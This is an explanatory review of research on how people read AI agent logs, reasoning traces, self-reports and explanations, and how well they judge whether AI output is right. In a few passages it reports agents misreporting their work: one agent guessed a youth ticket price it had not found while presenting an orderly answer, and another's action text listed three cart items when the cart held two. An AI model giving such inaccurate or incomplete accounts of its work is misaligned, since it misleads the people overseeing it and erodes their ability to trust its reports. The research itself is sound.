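# How people read and act on AI logs and explanations they cannot fully interpret

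## What do people see of an AI system's behaviour, and how is good use of it measured?

An AI agent carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a browser, files or a command line. The person who set the task often does something else in the meantime, then comes back to a result and some record of how the agent got there. Other AI systems give advice, for instance on a diagnosis or a price, and attach an explanation. In both cases, people must decide from what is on the screen whether to accept the output. Researchers in human-computer interaction and psychology study how well they decide.

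In one task from *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), a family of two adults and two small children wants to know how much annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium would save over day tickets for four visits in a year. The agent browses the web and returns an answer, along with a plan, a description of each action, summaries of groups of actions, and screenshots. Everything looks orderly, but the agent often estimated a youth price that it had failed to find. In a follow-up study, the researchers asked people to imagine coming back to finished tasks like this one and to say whether the answer was right. People could reply "yes", "no" or "insufficient information to confirm". For several tasks, the researchers came to count "insufficient" as a correct reply.

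### The kinds of record

The family's screen mixes several kinds of record, and they differ in who or what produced them.

The surrounding software produces the action log by recording each tool call the agent makes and its target, such as the file it opened or the command it ran. Because the agent doesn't write the log, *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) uses it to check what coding agents write about themselves. A log is good evidence that an action took place, but it doesn't record why the agent acted or which page it should have opened and didn't. Logs also get long. The paper's 5,475 programming sessions with a log contain 355,942 tool calls, about 65 per session. What users call "the log" often mixes recorded actions with text describing them. The interface in the aquarium study shows text about each action beside the screenshots, and in one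 run that text listed three items added to a shopping cart that held two.

The reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is text that the model writes before it answers. OpenAI says models use it to plan, work with tools and inspect alternatives. A reader can find an approach that the model tried and dropped, or an assumption that does not appear in the answer. The reader cannot conclude that the written steps produced the answer, because researchers have found cases where the two diverge.

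Most users of commercial products never see a reasoning trace. According to OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss*, developers can show the raw trace from gpt-oss, a family of models that anyone can download, but the company's hosted models do not currently offer it. Users may get a summary of the reasoning instead. Anthropic's developer guide *Thinking* explains that a different model writes the summary, that no setting returns the original, and that recent models return no reasoning text by default. Anthropic states that the summary preserves the key ideas, but a reader without the original can't check what the summary left out.

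A self-report is an agent's closing message telling the user what it did, such as editing files, running tests or fixing a bug. In older automation, operators relied on a display designed by an engineer, but a self-report, as Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich point out, comes from the same process as the behaviour it describes. Readers can check its claims against the log, but the self-report alone doesn't show what the agent left out.

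A post-hoc explanation is a justification that a system produces after its answer is fixed. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, produced such explanations by taking a language model's most likely answer to a multiple-choice question and prompting the model again to explain it. Because these explanations played no part in choosing the answer, they don't describe how the model reached it. They may still contain a sound argument, which someone who knows the subject can assess.

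Feature attribution is older and looks more technical. An algorithm works out how much each input contributed to a prediction and presents the result as scores, highlighted words or a coloured heatmap. One experiment re-analysed in *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) asked people to sort hotel reviews into genuine and fake, some with words highlighted and some with a heatmap. An attribution can show that a word pushed the prediction towards "fake", but not whether the word should have counted. Different attribution methods can also disagree about the same prediction from the same model, as *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) notes in its survey of earlier work.

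How much of this reaches users depends on the product. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the public documentation of 30 widely used agents as of the end of 2025. Ten gave detailed action traces with visible reasoning, and six gave summarised reasoning without a detailed record of tool use. Twelve offered no usage monitoring, or only a notice when the user hit a rate limit. Given Anthropic's policy, some of the reasoning counted as "visible" may well be summaries.

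### Where understanding fails

"Not understanding" a record can mean at least three things, and a remedy for one may do nothing for the others.

The simplest failure is that people don't understand the words or numbers they see. Someone who has never used a command line won't understand a shell command full of flags, and an attribution score of 0.31 means nothing to someone who doesn't know its scale. Plainer language or some training can fix this.

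A reader can understand every word of an explanation and still be wrong about how it relates to the model's computation. The explanations that Steyvers and colleagues collected were in ordinary English, but a participant who took one as an account of how the model reached its answer would have misunderstood it. Fluent prose is not evidence that an explanation is faithful, meaning that it matches what determined the output.

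The hardest failure to notice is a record that is accurate and understandable but doesn't show whether the output is right. Suppose the aquarium log correctly records that the agent opened a ticket page, copied a price and multiplied it by four, and the reader understands each step. If the aquarium charges different prices on different days, the reader still can't tell from the log whether the total is correct.

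Mishra and colleagues asked 240 people whether the prices of used cars were reasonable, with advice from an AI model. Some participants saw only the model's overall verdict. Others also saw one verdict based on the photographs and another based on the technical specifications. Each verdict was either "reasonable" or "overpriced", so the wording was easy to understand. The researchers chose the cars so that the overall advice was right 75% of the time whether or not the two partial verdicts agreed, which meant that agreement didn't make the advice more likely to be right. Participants who could see the agreement still followed the advice more often than those who couldn't. Seeing the partial verdicts conflict hardly changed participants' decisions.

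The researchers obtained the three verdicts from independent queries, so the overall advice did not combine the other two, although the display could easily lead a reader to think it did.

### What counts as good use

Overreliance means accepting a wrong AI output, and underreliance means rejecting a correct one. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments that measure one or both, and distinguishes these behaviours from trust, which is an attitude. People can report high trust in a system mainly because it tends to agree with them.

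Agreement also complicates the behavioural measures, because someone who accepts an answer they had already reached alone hasn't relied on the AI. So in 20 of the 22 experiments, participants first answer by themselves, then see the AI's advice, then revise. This is sensible for judging a skin lesion or a hotel review, but poorly suited to agents, since the aquarium family delegated the sum to avoid doing it themselves.

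Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) raise a more basic objection to counting accepted errors. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, they argue that the count doesn't separate following the AI too often overall from following it on the wrong occasions. A person who follows a mostly reliable system will accept some of its errors even when nothing on the screen could have revealed them.

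They compare real people with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information and chooses, case by case, between the person's own first answer and the AI's. They then work out the best score someone could get while following the AI exactly as often as the real person does. The difference between the ideal decision-maker's score and this best score is the loss from relying on the AI too much or too little. The difference between this best score and the person's actual score is the loss from failing to tell good advice from bad.

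That second ability is called discrimination. Its simplest measure is the percentage of right outputs a person accepts minus the percentage of wrong outputs they accept. It is zero for someone who accepts everything, accepts nothing, or decides by tossing a coin.

Berger and colleagues measured how well people tell right AI advice from wrong, using ten datasets with over 41,000 judgements on subjects from skin cancer to deepfake videos. When people's first answer differed from the AI's, they switched to the AI's answer 34% of the time when it was right and 20% of the time when it was wrong. The 14-point difference measures their discrimination, and they usually kept their first answer either way. The analysis used signal detection theory, a method from psychology that separates the ability to tell two things apart from a general leaning towards yes or no.

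Calibration is the match between how confident people are and how often they are right. In the experiments of Steyvers and colleagues, participants estimated the probability that the AI's answer was correct. The researchers grouped these estimates into bands and, for each band, took the gap between the average estimate and the share of answers that were correct. The score was the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of estimates in each band, with zero being perfect.

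A person can get a perfect calibration score while knowing nothing about any particular answer. If an AI is right 75% of the time, someone who gives 75% confidence to every answer is perfectly calibrated but has no discrimination. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) makes the same distinction for models' own confidence, between estimating the average error rate and identifying which answers are wrong.

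Steyvers and colleagues measured discrimination as how often a randomly chosen right answer received a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. Chance gives 0.5. People reading the models' ordinary explanations scored about 0.6, while the models' internal probabilities scored between 0.75 and 0.78. The models are now several generations old, but the gap illustrates how explanations can fail to convey available information that could help people tell right answers from wrong ones.

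False confidence is a rise in confidence without a matching rise in accuracy. The same researchers produced it by varying only the length of the text. Some participants saw a bare statement of about nine words, such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]". Others saw the same degree of certainty followed by a full rationale, typically 64 to 115 words long. The long versions made people more confident in the answer but did not help them tell right answers from wrong. Their discrimination scores were 0.54 with the long versions and 0.57 with the bare statements.

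### Why accuracy alone can mislead

The obvious way to test an explanation is to see whether people make more correct decisions with it, meaning that they accept right answers and reject wrong ones. An invented example shows what can go wrong. Without an explanation, a reader accepts 70% of an AI's right answers and 50% of its wrong ones. With an explanation, both figures rise by 15 percentage points, to 85% and 65%.

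| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 70% | 85% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 50% | 65% |
| Discrimination | 20 points | 20 points |
| Correct judgements in 100, if the AI is right 80 times | 66 | 75 |
| Correct judgements in 100, if the AI is right 50 times | 60 | 60 |

When the AI is right 80 times in 100, the reader without an explanation accepts 56 right answers and rejects 10 wrong ones, which makes 66. With the explanation the figures are 68 and 7, which makes 75. That looks like a success. Yet acceptance went up by the same 15 points for right and wrong answers alike, and the gain came entirely from the AI being right more often than not. At 50 in 100 it vanishes. At 20 in 100 the explanation would do harm, taking the reader from 54 correct judgements down to 45. (On the signal-detection scale, which stretches differences near 0% and 100%,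 discrimination does creep up, from about 0.52 to 0.65. The shift towards saying yes is much the larger change.)

The used-car experiment by Mishra and colleagues had a very similar result. Acceptance of right advice rose from 67.8% with the barest display to 77.4% with the richest, which showed all three verdicts with an explanation for each. Acceptance of wrong advice also rose, from 56.2% to 64.6%, so discrimination, the gap between the two rates, barely changed, from 11.6 points to 12.8. Correct decisions rose from 61.8% to 66.9%, but if the AI had been right only half the time and people had behaved the same way, that gain of five points would have shrunk to less than one. A participant who accepted every verdict would have scored 75%, well above the average in any group.

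The rise in acceptance of wrong advice is the less certain half of that result, because only a quarter of the trials gave wrong advice. The difference across the four versions of the display was not statistically significant, but it became so when the researchers pooled the groups that saw the partial verdicts and compared them with the groups that didn't.

Measuring accuracy alone can also miss changes in how people use an AI's recommendations. In preliminary results from *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022), people who saw an added explanation seemed to follow correct recommendations more often but override fewer wrong ones. These two effects offset each other, so accuracy stayed near 66%.

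*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes work that measures only whether a person and an AI together do better than the person alone, without measuring overreliance or underreliance. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) raises the resulting doubt about a group of favourable studies, whose explanations may have improved people's decisions or may simply have persuaded them to trust the AI.

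Accepting more of an AI's output can be good. In the hotel-review experiment, the AI was right 87% of the time and unaided people 51%, close to chance, and Berger and colleagues calculate that taking more of the advice would have helped people a good deal. But the benefit depends on how reliable the AI is and how much harm each kind of mistake does. In the invented example, where the AI is right 80 times in 100, the explanation leads the reader to reject 12 fewer right answers and accept 3 more wrong ones. If accepting a wrong answer does more than four times as much harm as rejecting a right one, as it easily could when the agent is about to delete files or send a payment, the reader is better off without the explanation. An accuracy figure alone isn't enough to work this out, so studies need to report what people did with right outputs and with wrong outputs separately.

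## Why does a detailed account feel like understanding?

The long rationales that Steyvers and colleagues tested made people more confident but no better at judging answers. Psychologists had been studying similar errors for decades. People can mistake a rough idea of how something works, such as a zip, for a detailed one. They may respond to the presence of a reason without weighing it, as when someone asks to use a photocopier, or rate an explanation more highly because it includes irrelevant science, such as brain scan findings. They can also mistake other people's knowledge for their own. The evidence for these errors is uneven, and the best-known experiment is one of the weakest.

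### Knowing what a thing does and knowing how it works

Most people who use a zip every day would say they know how it works. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil (2002) tested whether people still believe this after trying to explain the zip, and they called the error they found the illusion of explanatory depth. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their procedure. Participants learned to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, and then rated how well they understood the workings of 48 items, such as a zip or a can opener. For four of the items, they wrote a step-by-step causal explanation, answered a question that required understanding the mechanism, and read an expert's account. They then rated their understanding again on the same scale.

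People rated their understanding lower after writing an explanation than before. Rozenblit and Keil found that people overestimated themselves less on facts such as national capitals, the plots of films and procedures such as cooking pasta than on how things work, so tests making people modest can't fully explain the drop. The illusion was strongest for devices with visible working parts, perhaps because people think they already know what they could work out by looking at the device. An agent's screenshots and action descriptions also make many working parts visible.

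People may overestimate their understanding partly because of how they interpret the question. According to *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing*, people can confuse knowing how to operate a device with knowing how its parts produce its behaviour, and English wording makes this easier to do. Someone who asks "How does this work?" while pairing a phone with a speaker wants instructions, not an explanation of short-range radio. If people rate their understanding by how well they can operate something, they can sincerely report that they understand it well. Similarly, readers of an action log could easily follow every step and feel that they understand the answer without having asked why the agent chose one web page or price over another.

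In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) looked for the illusion in people without technical training who were reading feature attributions. The attributions came from SHAP, a widely used method that divides the gap between a single prediction and an average one into a contribution from each input. Forty people took part in moderated sessions and another 107 did the task online, with a spreadsheet-like interface. They had to infer how the model behaved in general from explanations of individual predictions.

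Working out how a model behaves in general from explanations of single cases is harder than it looks. Suppose a high income adds 12 points to one loan applicant's score. A reader may conclude that a high income is always worth 12 points, but it might add only 3 for an applicant with large debts. Participants' sense of understanding fell when the researchers examined it, much as it had with zips and can openers. They had mistaken accurate information about particular cases for an understanding of the model.

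### Reasons without content

*The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, 1978) reports the best-known evidence that people respond to the form of an explanation. At a library photocopier in the Graduate Center of the City University of New York, an experimenter approached 120 people just before they paid for their copies and asked to go first, with either 5 or 20 pages. Some people heard only the request. Others also heard an empty reason, "because I have to make copies", or a real one, "because I'm in a rush". The researchers counted the favour as small if the experimenter had fewer pages than the other person, and as large if the experimenter had more.

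If people weigh what they hear, the empty reason should work no better than no reason, since anyone asking to use a photocopier has copies to make. Langer and colleagues predicted that people would instead follow a habitual script and agree to a favour when it came with a reason, unless the favour was big enough to make them think.

| People who agreed | No reason | Empty reason | Real reason |
|---|---|---|---|
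| Small favour | 9 of 15 (60%) | 14 of 15 (93%) | 15 of 16 (94%) |
| Large favour | 6 of 25 (24%) | 6 of 25 (24%) | 10 of 24 (42%) |

The results matched the prediction. For a small favour, the empty reason worked as well as the real one, and for a large favour it had no effect. However, the whole effect of the empty reason was a difference of five people out of 15, and one of the two experimenters ran half of the sessions knowing what the study was meant to show.

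The statistician Andrew Gelman (2024) reworked the figures in *Mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness*. The gap of 33 percentage points for small favours has a standard error of 14 points, so it is only just statistically significant by the usual threshold. Testing the claim that the empty reason works for small favours but not for large ones requires comparing the two gaps, which differ by 33 points with a standard error of 19. We therefore can't be sure that the effect disappeared with the larger request, or that it existed at all.

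Most people agreed to a small favour when given no reason, and three-quarters of those given an empty reason refused a large one. Later writers have often left out the large favour. Gelman quotes the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who wrote, contrary to these results, that people rejected requests made without a reason and accepted almost anything with the form of an explanation.

*Mindlessness or mindfulness* (Folkes, 1985) tried to repeat the photocopier finding with new wordings, without success. In the first study, with 82 people, fewer agreed when the reason was "because I don't want to wait" than when it was "because I feel really sick", which suggests that they were listening to the reason. Two further studies, with 42 and 96 people, did not reproduce the original pattern. The conditions and wording differed slightly from the original, so these were not exact repeats. Langer and colleagues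 replied that people are sometimes mindful and sometimes not, which is a much weaker claim than the one their original study is famous for.

A less famous experiment in the original paper bears on written records. The researchers mailed a pointless five-item questionnaire to physicians and to people picked at random from the telephone directory. Some cover letters had a familiar form, such as a polite request with a signature, while others had an odd one, such as a curt demand with a signature. Among the physicians, 55% returned the questionnaire when the letter looked familiar and 32% when it looked odd. The familiar form brought no advantage among people from the directory, of whom 20% replied to a familiar letter and 37% to an odd one. Langer and colleagues thought that physicians, with their long experience of such letters, had learned to respond to the layout. Each group had only about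 20 people, so the result is at most suggestive.

*The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband, Buschek and colleagues, 2019) applied the photocopier design to software. A placebic explanation has the form of a justification but gives no information. Thirty people with a background in IT used a mock-up of a diet app to plan meals for an imaginary mother. She wanted to lose weight but disliked salad, and preferred to avoid it if that wouldn't slow her progress much. For lunch, the app recommended salad and offered two alternatives.

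Ten participants saw no explanations. Ten saw placebic ones, such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm." The last ten saw real ones, which described how the system calculated calories and nutrients and gave its level of certainty. On a five-point scale, the median response to "I trust the algorithm and its recommendations" was 3 without explanations, 4 with placebic ones and 5 with real ones. Eight of the ten people in the placebic group agreed that the explanations had made the algorithm's workings more understandable, though the explanations contained no information about how it worked.

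The groups' choices also differed. None of the ten people without explanations chose the salad, and all ten cited the mother's dislike of it. Four out of ten chose it in each of the other groups. This resembles the photocopier result, but a split of four to none between groups of ten would arise by chance about 9 times in 100. The placebic text also stated that the user would get the best result with the recommended meal because the algorithm had calculated it. That is a poor reason, but it is still a claim about the salad, and the four people who followed it said they wanted the best result for the mother. Some of the effect may therefore come from the promise of the best result and not from the word "because".

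Eiband and colleagues draw a lesson about study design that is more reliable than their numerical results. Researchers usually compare people who see an explanation with people who see none. If the first group trusts the AI more, the cause could be what the explanation says or simply that it is there. Adding a third group that sees an explanation with no information in it separates the two causes.

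### The appeal of irrelevant technical detail

Real logs and explanations often contain true, specialised material that has little to do with whether the answer is right. The closest psychological research is about neuroscience. Deena Weisberg and colleagues (2008) gave people descriptions of 18 psychological findings and asked them to rate an explanation of each.

One of the findings was the "curse of knowledge," the tendency of people who know a fact to overestimate how many others know it. A good explanation gave a mechanism, which was that people have trouble switching to another person's point of view. A bad one was that people make more mistakes when they judge what others know, which only restates the finding. In half of the cases, the researchers added that brain scans linked the curse to frontal lobe circuitry involved in self-knowledge. This doesn't explain the curse, because every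 mental process involves some part of the brain.

The original study compared 81 novices, 22 students in a neuroscience class and 48 experts. All three groups preferred good explanations to bad ones. Adding an irrelevant sentence about neuroscience made bad explanations more satisfying to novices and students, but not to experts. Experts liked good explanations less when the sentence was included.

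Weisberg and colleagues showed participants only text, as Farah and Hook point out in *The Seductive Allure of “Seductive Allure”*, yet people sometimes cite this study as proof that brain images are persuasive.

The effect has held up better than the photocopier result. *Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment* (Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues, 2024) collected 1,624 ratings from 430 people online, on a scale from −3 to +3. Irrelevant neuroscience raised the ratings of people with less expertise, and the boost shrank as expertise grew. But the researchers found no sign that it helped bad explanations more than good ones. In the terms used for AI advice, it made people more generous without measurably reducing their ability to tell good explanations from bad ones, which was already poor. Good explanations averaged 0.89 and bad ones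 0.20, a narrow gap given that the bad ones explained nothing. Even some researchers with years of experience in neuroscience rated bad explanations a 2 or a 3.

The same paper reports a classroom version with a different result. Between 2008 and 2022, 887 biology and biochemistry students each rated one explanation of the curse of knowledge on a scale from −2 to +2. The good explanation scored 0.83 without neuroscience and 0.28 with it. The bad one scored close to zero either way. The test used only one item, and results varied a lot from year to year, but it shows that technical padding can lower an explanation's rating.

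Väth and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 60 experiments, with about 13,800 participants, which found that irrelevant detail had a mild but reliable effect overall. The effect was larger when people judged their own satisfaction or understanding than when they gave jury verdicts or rated how convincing something was. Irrelevant detail may therefore affect how informed people feel more than it affects what they decide.

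Length also seems to make explanations more satisfying. *Deconstructing the Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations* (Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins, 2015) found that people were more satisfied with longer explanations and, independently, with ones containing neuroscience. When 255 people compared a good and a bad explanation, they generally picked the good one, except when only the bad one mentioned neuroscience. In another study, with 159 people, plain references to the brain were as appealing as jargon. So translating a technical record into everyday words helps people who can't read the original, but it would not necessarily remove the appeal of its irrelevant parts.

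People also like explanations that name more causes or add an empty label for the phenomenon, according to research summarised in *People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena*. An entry such as "performed multi-source price verification" in an agent's log could have the same effect, because it names a step without showing what the agent checked.

### Ease of reading and borrowed knowledge

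Processing fluency is how easily people take in information. Familiar words, a clear layout and an orderly argument make reading easier, and people tend to treat that ease as a sign that they have understood the text or that it is true. The habit is reasonable when clear writing usually comes from people who know their subject. Language models write fluently even when they are wrong, so ease of reading is a poor guide to whether their answers are correct.

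There is still little direct evidence that fluency explains how people respond to AI reasoning. In an experiment with 559 people, Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (*Explaining Too Much?*, 2026) found that how pleasant people found the AI to use, not how much they trusted it, linked seeing its reasoning to overestimating their own scores. They interpret this as a fluency effect, but they did not vary fluency while holding length constant, a test they leave for future work.

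Fernandes and colleagues cite *Harder Than You Think* (Fisher and Oppenheimer, 2021) for the claim that fluent explanations inflate people's sense of understanding. But *Harder Than You Think* is about a related error, in which people fail to notice how much outside help they have had. In eight experiments with 2,440 participants on recalling facts, remembering events and solving problems, people judged their own ability more accurately when the help came after a delay, or when they had to choose to get it.

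How soon an answer arrives could affect how much people think they would have worked out alone. Someone who struggles with a crossword clue for a minute and then looks up the answer knows that they needed help. If a friend calls out the answer after two seconds, they may well feel that they were about to get it. Similarly, AI systems usually give an answer and its rationale soon after the question, before the user has found out how far they would have got without help.

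People can even count someone else's understanding as their own when that person hasn't explained anything to them. *You Understand, So I Understand* reports a replication of earlier work in which about 290 people read scientific information along with a statement that scientists did or did not understand it. Participants rated their own understanding at 3.11 on average when told that scientists understood the information, and at 2.70 when told that scientists did not. They also rated their ability to explain it higher when scientists understood it, at 3.09 compared with 2.72.

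A screen full of an AI's working probably sometimes has this effect. The review *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that easy access to search engines and AI could enlarge the illusion of explanatory depth, because people feel they know what they can readily look up and may mistake a shallow answer from an authority for a deep one. The conference poster *Fulfilling Curiosity with AI* (Aslanov, 2025) reports early evidence that using ChatGPT does magnify the illusion, as earlier experiments found for internet searches.

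### When more detail lowers confidence

Detail doesn't always reassure people. René Kizilcec's *How Much Information?* (2016) describes a field experiment in an online course where students graded one another's work. Software combined the marks from several students into a final grade and corrected for harsh or lenient graders. Some students saw only their grade, others also read an explanation of how the software worked, and a third group saw the raw marks and the adjustments as well.

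Students who got the grade they expected trusted the system about equally whatever they saw. Students whose grade was lower than expected trusted it less if they saw only the grade. An account of the procedure restored their trust, but adding the raw marks lowered it again. A likely reason is that disappointed students could dispute the marks, for example where the software had scaled down one classmate's generous score. Kizilcec measured trust, so the drop doesn't show that these students had become better at recognising unfair grades.

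The disappointed students could compare the detail with the grade they thought they deserved. Weisberg's experts could judge the detail they were given because they knew what a brain scan can and cannot explain. Some users of the diet app could also judge what they were told. Five of the ten people who saw the real explanations turned down the salad, despite the system's high certainty, because its benefit over the other meals looked too small to override the mother's taste. They could reason this way only because the app had given them figures. The placebic version gave users nothing to evaluate, and three people in that group said it didn't give them enough information to ignore the mother's wishes.

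Confidence also falls when people have to use the detail. Rozenblit and Keil's participants felt they understood a zip until they had to write down how it works, and people reading SHAP attributions became less confident when the researchers tested them. In the photocopier study, the quality of the reason seemed to matter only when the favour was large, which would fit here too if that result were solid.

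In the used-car experiment by Mishra and colleagues, people saw the AI's partial verdicts contradict each other and hardly changed their decisions. A conflict with something the reader already believes, or a task that exposes a gap in what the reader knows, seems to matter more than conflicting information on the screen. This comparison draws on studies that measured different things, including trust, satisfaction, compliance and self-rated understanding, and no single experiment has tested it.

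If this is right, people who delegate whole tasks to agents are at a disadvantage. The family asking about aquarium passes had no estimate of its own, and nobody had to explain how the agent got its total. More detail in the record would probably make them more confident, even if the agent had guessed the youth price.

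## Do explanations of predictions help people catch wrong ones?

Long before people delegated whole tasks to AI agents, researchers studied how people decide whether to accept a single prediction from an AI model, such as whether a hotel review is fake or what a flat will sell for. Many researchers expected explanations to improve these decisions, because someone who can see the reasons behind a prediction should notice when they are bad and reject the prediction.

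In most experiments, explanations do little to help people catch an AI's mistakes, and they tend to make people more willing to accept its predictions. The experiments in which explanations did help have enough in common to suggest when an explanation is useful.

### What happens on average

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined the results of 27 articles in which people chose between fixed options. (XAI stands for "explainable AI".) Adding an explanation to AI advice improved people's performance by a small amount, based on data from 7,706 participants. Even that average may be too high, because studies with a higher risk of bias tended to report larger gains. Across 4,589 participants, people who had explained advice did better than people who had no help, but that comparison doesn't separate the effect of the explanation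 from the effect of the advice.

Haag found no significant difference between the effects of feature attributions, examples of similar cases, and counterfactuals, which show what would have to change for the model to give a different answer.

An older and better-known analysis, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), set a higher standard by testing whether a person and an AI together do better than the better of the two alone. It covered 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measured differences with Hedges' g, which is the gap between two average scores divided by the typical spread of individual scores.

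On the measures the researchers used, people working with an AI did better on average than people working alone, with a fairly large effect of 0.64. But they did worse on average than the better of the person or the AI working alone, with an effect of −0.23 (95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). Whether the AI gave an explanation made no significant difference to either figure, and Vaccaro and colleagues suggested that researchers might give explanations less attention.

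Who was better at the task did matter. When people alone outperformed the AI, the combination beat both, by 0.46 on average. When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone, by 0.54 on average. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an earlier study that used the same screen layout for several tasks, with an AI that was right 73% of the time. On fake hotel reviews, people scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, which was lower than the AI's own score. On identifying birds, they scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. One plausible reason is that people who know birds can also tell when the AI has got one wrong.

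The same team has since built an automated successor that uses AI agents to find papers and extract results. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covers 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. The overall pattern is similar. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53, but in the smaller set of experiments that also tested the AI alone, they did worse than whichever was better, people alone or the AI alone, by 0.35.

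This time explanations did seem to matter, because the gain over people alone was larger when the AI gave one. But the analysis was exploratory and didn't correct for the number of comparisons, and experiments with explanations may differ from the rest in other ways. The gain is also measured against unaided people, so explanations could have increased it merely by persuading people to follow a mostly reliable AI. The analysis also leaves out simple predictive models, which most older research on explaining predictions used, so it doesn't replace the 2024 result for those models.

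### Early successes and a fairer test

Persuasion of this kind probably accounts for much of the early optimism about explanations. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, reviewed experiments that had reported benefits from explanations. People given an AI and its explanations did better than people alone, but the AI alone would have done better still, as these three examples show.

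| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI and explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 51.1% | 87.0% | 74.6% |
| Predicting someone's income category | 65% | 75% | 73% |
| Judging the nutritional content of food | 46% | 75% | 74% |

Bansal and colleagues therefore chose questions on which the AI and unaided people were about equally accurate. People would then not improve their accuracy by always agreeing with the AI, and would have to work out when it was right.

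The experiment ran online with 1,626 people, each doing one of three tasks. Some judged whether 50 beer reviews were positive or negative, and others did the same for 50 book reviews. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews. A third group answered 20 logic questions like those on the LSAT, the American law school entrance test, where the AI was right 65% of the time. Pay depended on accuracy, and people judging reviews could earn an extra bonus for scoring above 90%, which nobody could reach by copying the AI.

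One group in each task saw the AI's answer and its confidence as a percentage. Other groups also saw explanations. For the reviews, these were highlighted words or phrases that supported the AI's answer. For the logic questions, they were short written arguments based on a test-preparation book. The book explained only the correct answers, so the researchers wrote equally fluent arguments for the wrong options, which participants saw when the AI recommended a wrong answer.

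The AI's answer and confidence helped people even without an explanation. On the beer reviews, people scored 82% alone and 89% when shown the answer and confidence, compared with 84% for the AI alone. Adding highlights for the AI's answer gave 88%. Explanations did not significantly improve on showing just the answer and confidence in any of the three tasks.

On the beer reviews and the logic questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, so their average accuracy stayed flat. In the review tasks, one of the researchers also picked out the most convincing phrases by hand. People rated these explanations as more useful than the automatic ones but didn't make better decisions with them.

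Bansal and colleagues also tried explaining both possible answers when the AI was unsure. People then agreed with it less often, as intended, but overall accuracy stayed about the same. Doubting the AI's answer only helps if the person can then find the right one. The AI also made some errors with high confidence, and in those cases nothing in the display suggested that the answer was wrong.

The book reviews were an exception. When the AI got a review wrong, people were about 5% more accurate if they saw an explanation of its answer than if they saw only its confidence. Most people working alone got those reviews right, so the AI's mistakes were probably obvious. Participants may have noticed a few and become more careful. Thirty per cent of the people judging reviews said they mostly ignored the AI, compared with 11% of those answering logic questions.

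The researchers also read a sample of participants' descriptions of how they had used the AI. Among people who had seen explanations, 42% mentioned using them, 9% said they used them to skim the text faster, and only 5% said they used them to check the AI's reasoning. Checking was rarest for the logic questions, where it would have taken the most work.

### People who understood the model and missed its mistakes

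Some designers instead use a model simple enough to show in full. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested this in four experiments with 3,800 people, who estimated the prices of flats on New York's Upper West Side with a model's help.

The model predicted a flat's price by multiplying its features by fixed amounts and adding the results. Each bathroom added $350,000 and each square foot $1,000. Some participants saw these amounts, while others saw only the predicted price. The researchers also varied whether the model used two features or eight, while keeping its predictions almost the same. Any difference in people's behaviour therefore had to come from how the screen presented the model.

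The first experiment had 1,250 participants. For each of 12 flats, most of them guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then estimated the price themselves. A comparison group had no model. Ten of the flats were ordinary. The last was an invented flat of 726 square feet with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model didn't account for how many bathrooms a one-bedroom flat can sensibly have, and its price for this one included $700,000 for the two extra.

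People who could see the workings of the two-feature model were the best at guessing its predictions, so in that sense they understood it. On ordinary flats, they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw an eight-feature model without its workings, although everyone would have done better by copying the model. On the flat with three bathrooms, people who could see the workings, including the $350,000 figure, corrected the inflated price less than people who couldn't.

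Another test used a real flat with one bedroom and two bathrooms, which the model also overpriced. People without the model estimated the flat's price better than people who had it. Among those who had the model, seeing how it worked made their estimates worse.

A second experiment cut prices to a tenth, in case New York prices had confused people, and the results were much the same. In the third, participants estimated the prices of all 12 flats before they learned they would get advice. This time, people who saw the model's workings corrected its large errors as well as everyone else did.

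The researchers suspected information overload. A screen full of figures about the model may distract people from the flat itself, whereas people who have already priced the flat have looked at it properly. In the fourth experiment, some participants were told in a red message that a flat had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. As before, people who saw the model's workings corrected its errors less than people who didn't, but this difference essentially disappeared among those shown the message.

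That result fits the overload explanation but doesn't establish it. A message telling people where to look would also help people who had relaxed because they felt they understood the model. The evidence on the number of features only partly supports overload too. The eight-feature display, which put many more figures on the screen than the two-feature one, led to the worst estimates for ordinary flats. But the number of features had no strong effect on whether people corrected the large errors, and overload was supposed to explain why they failed to correct them.

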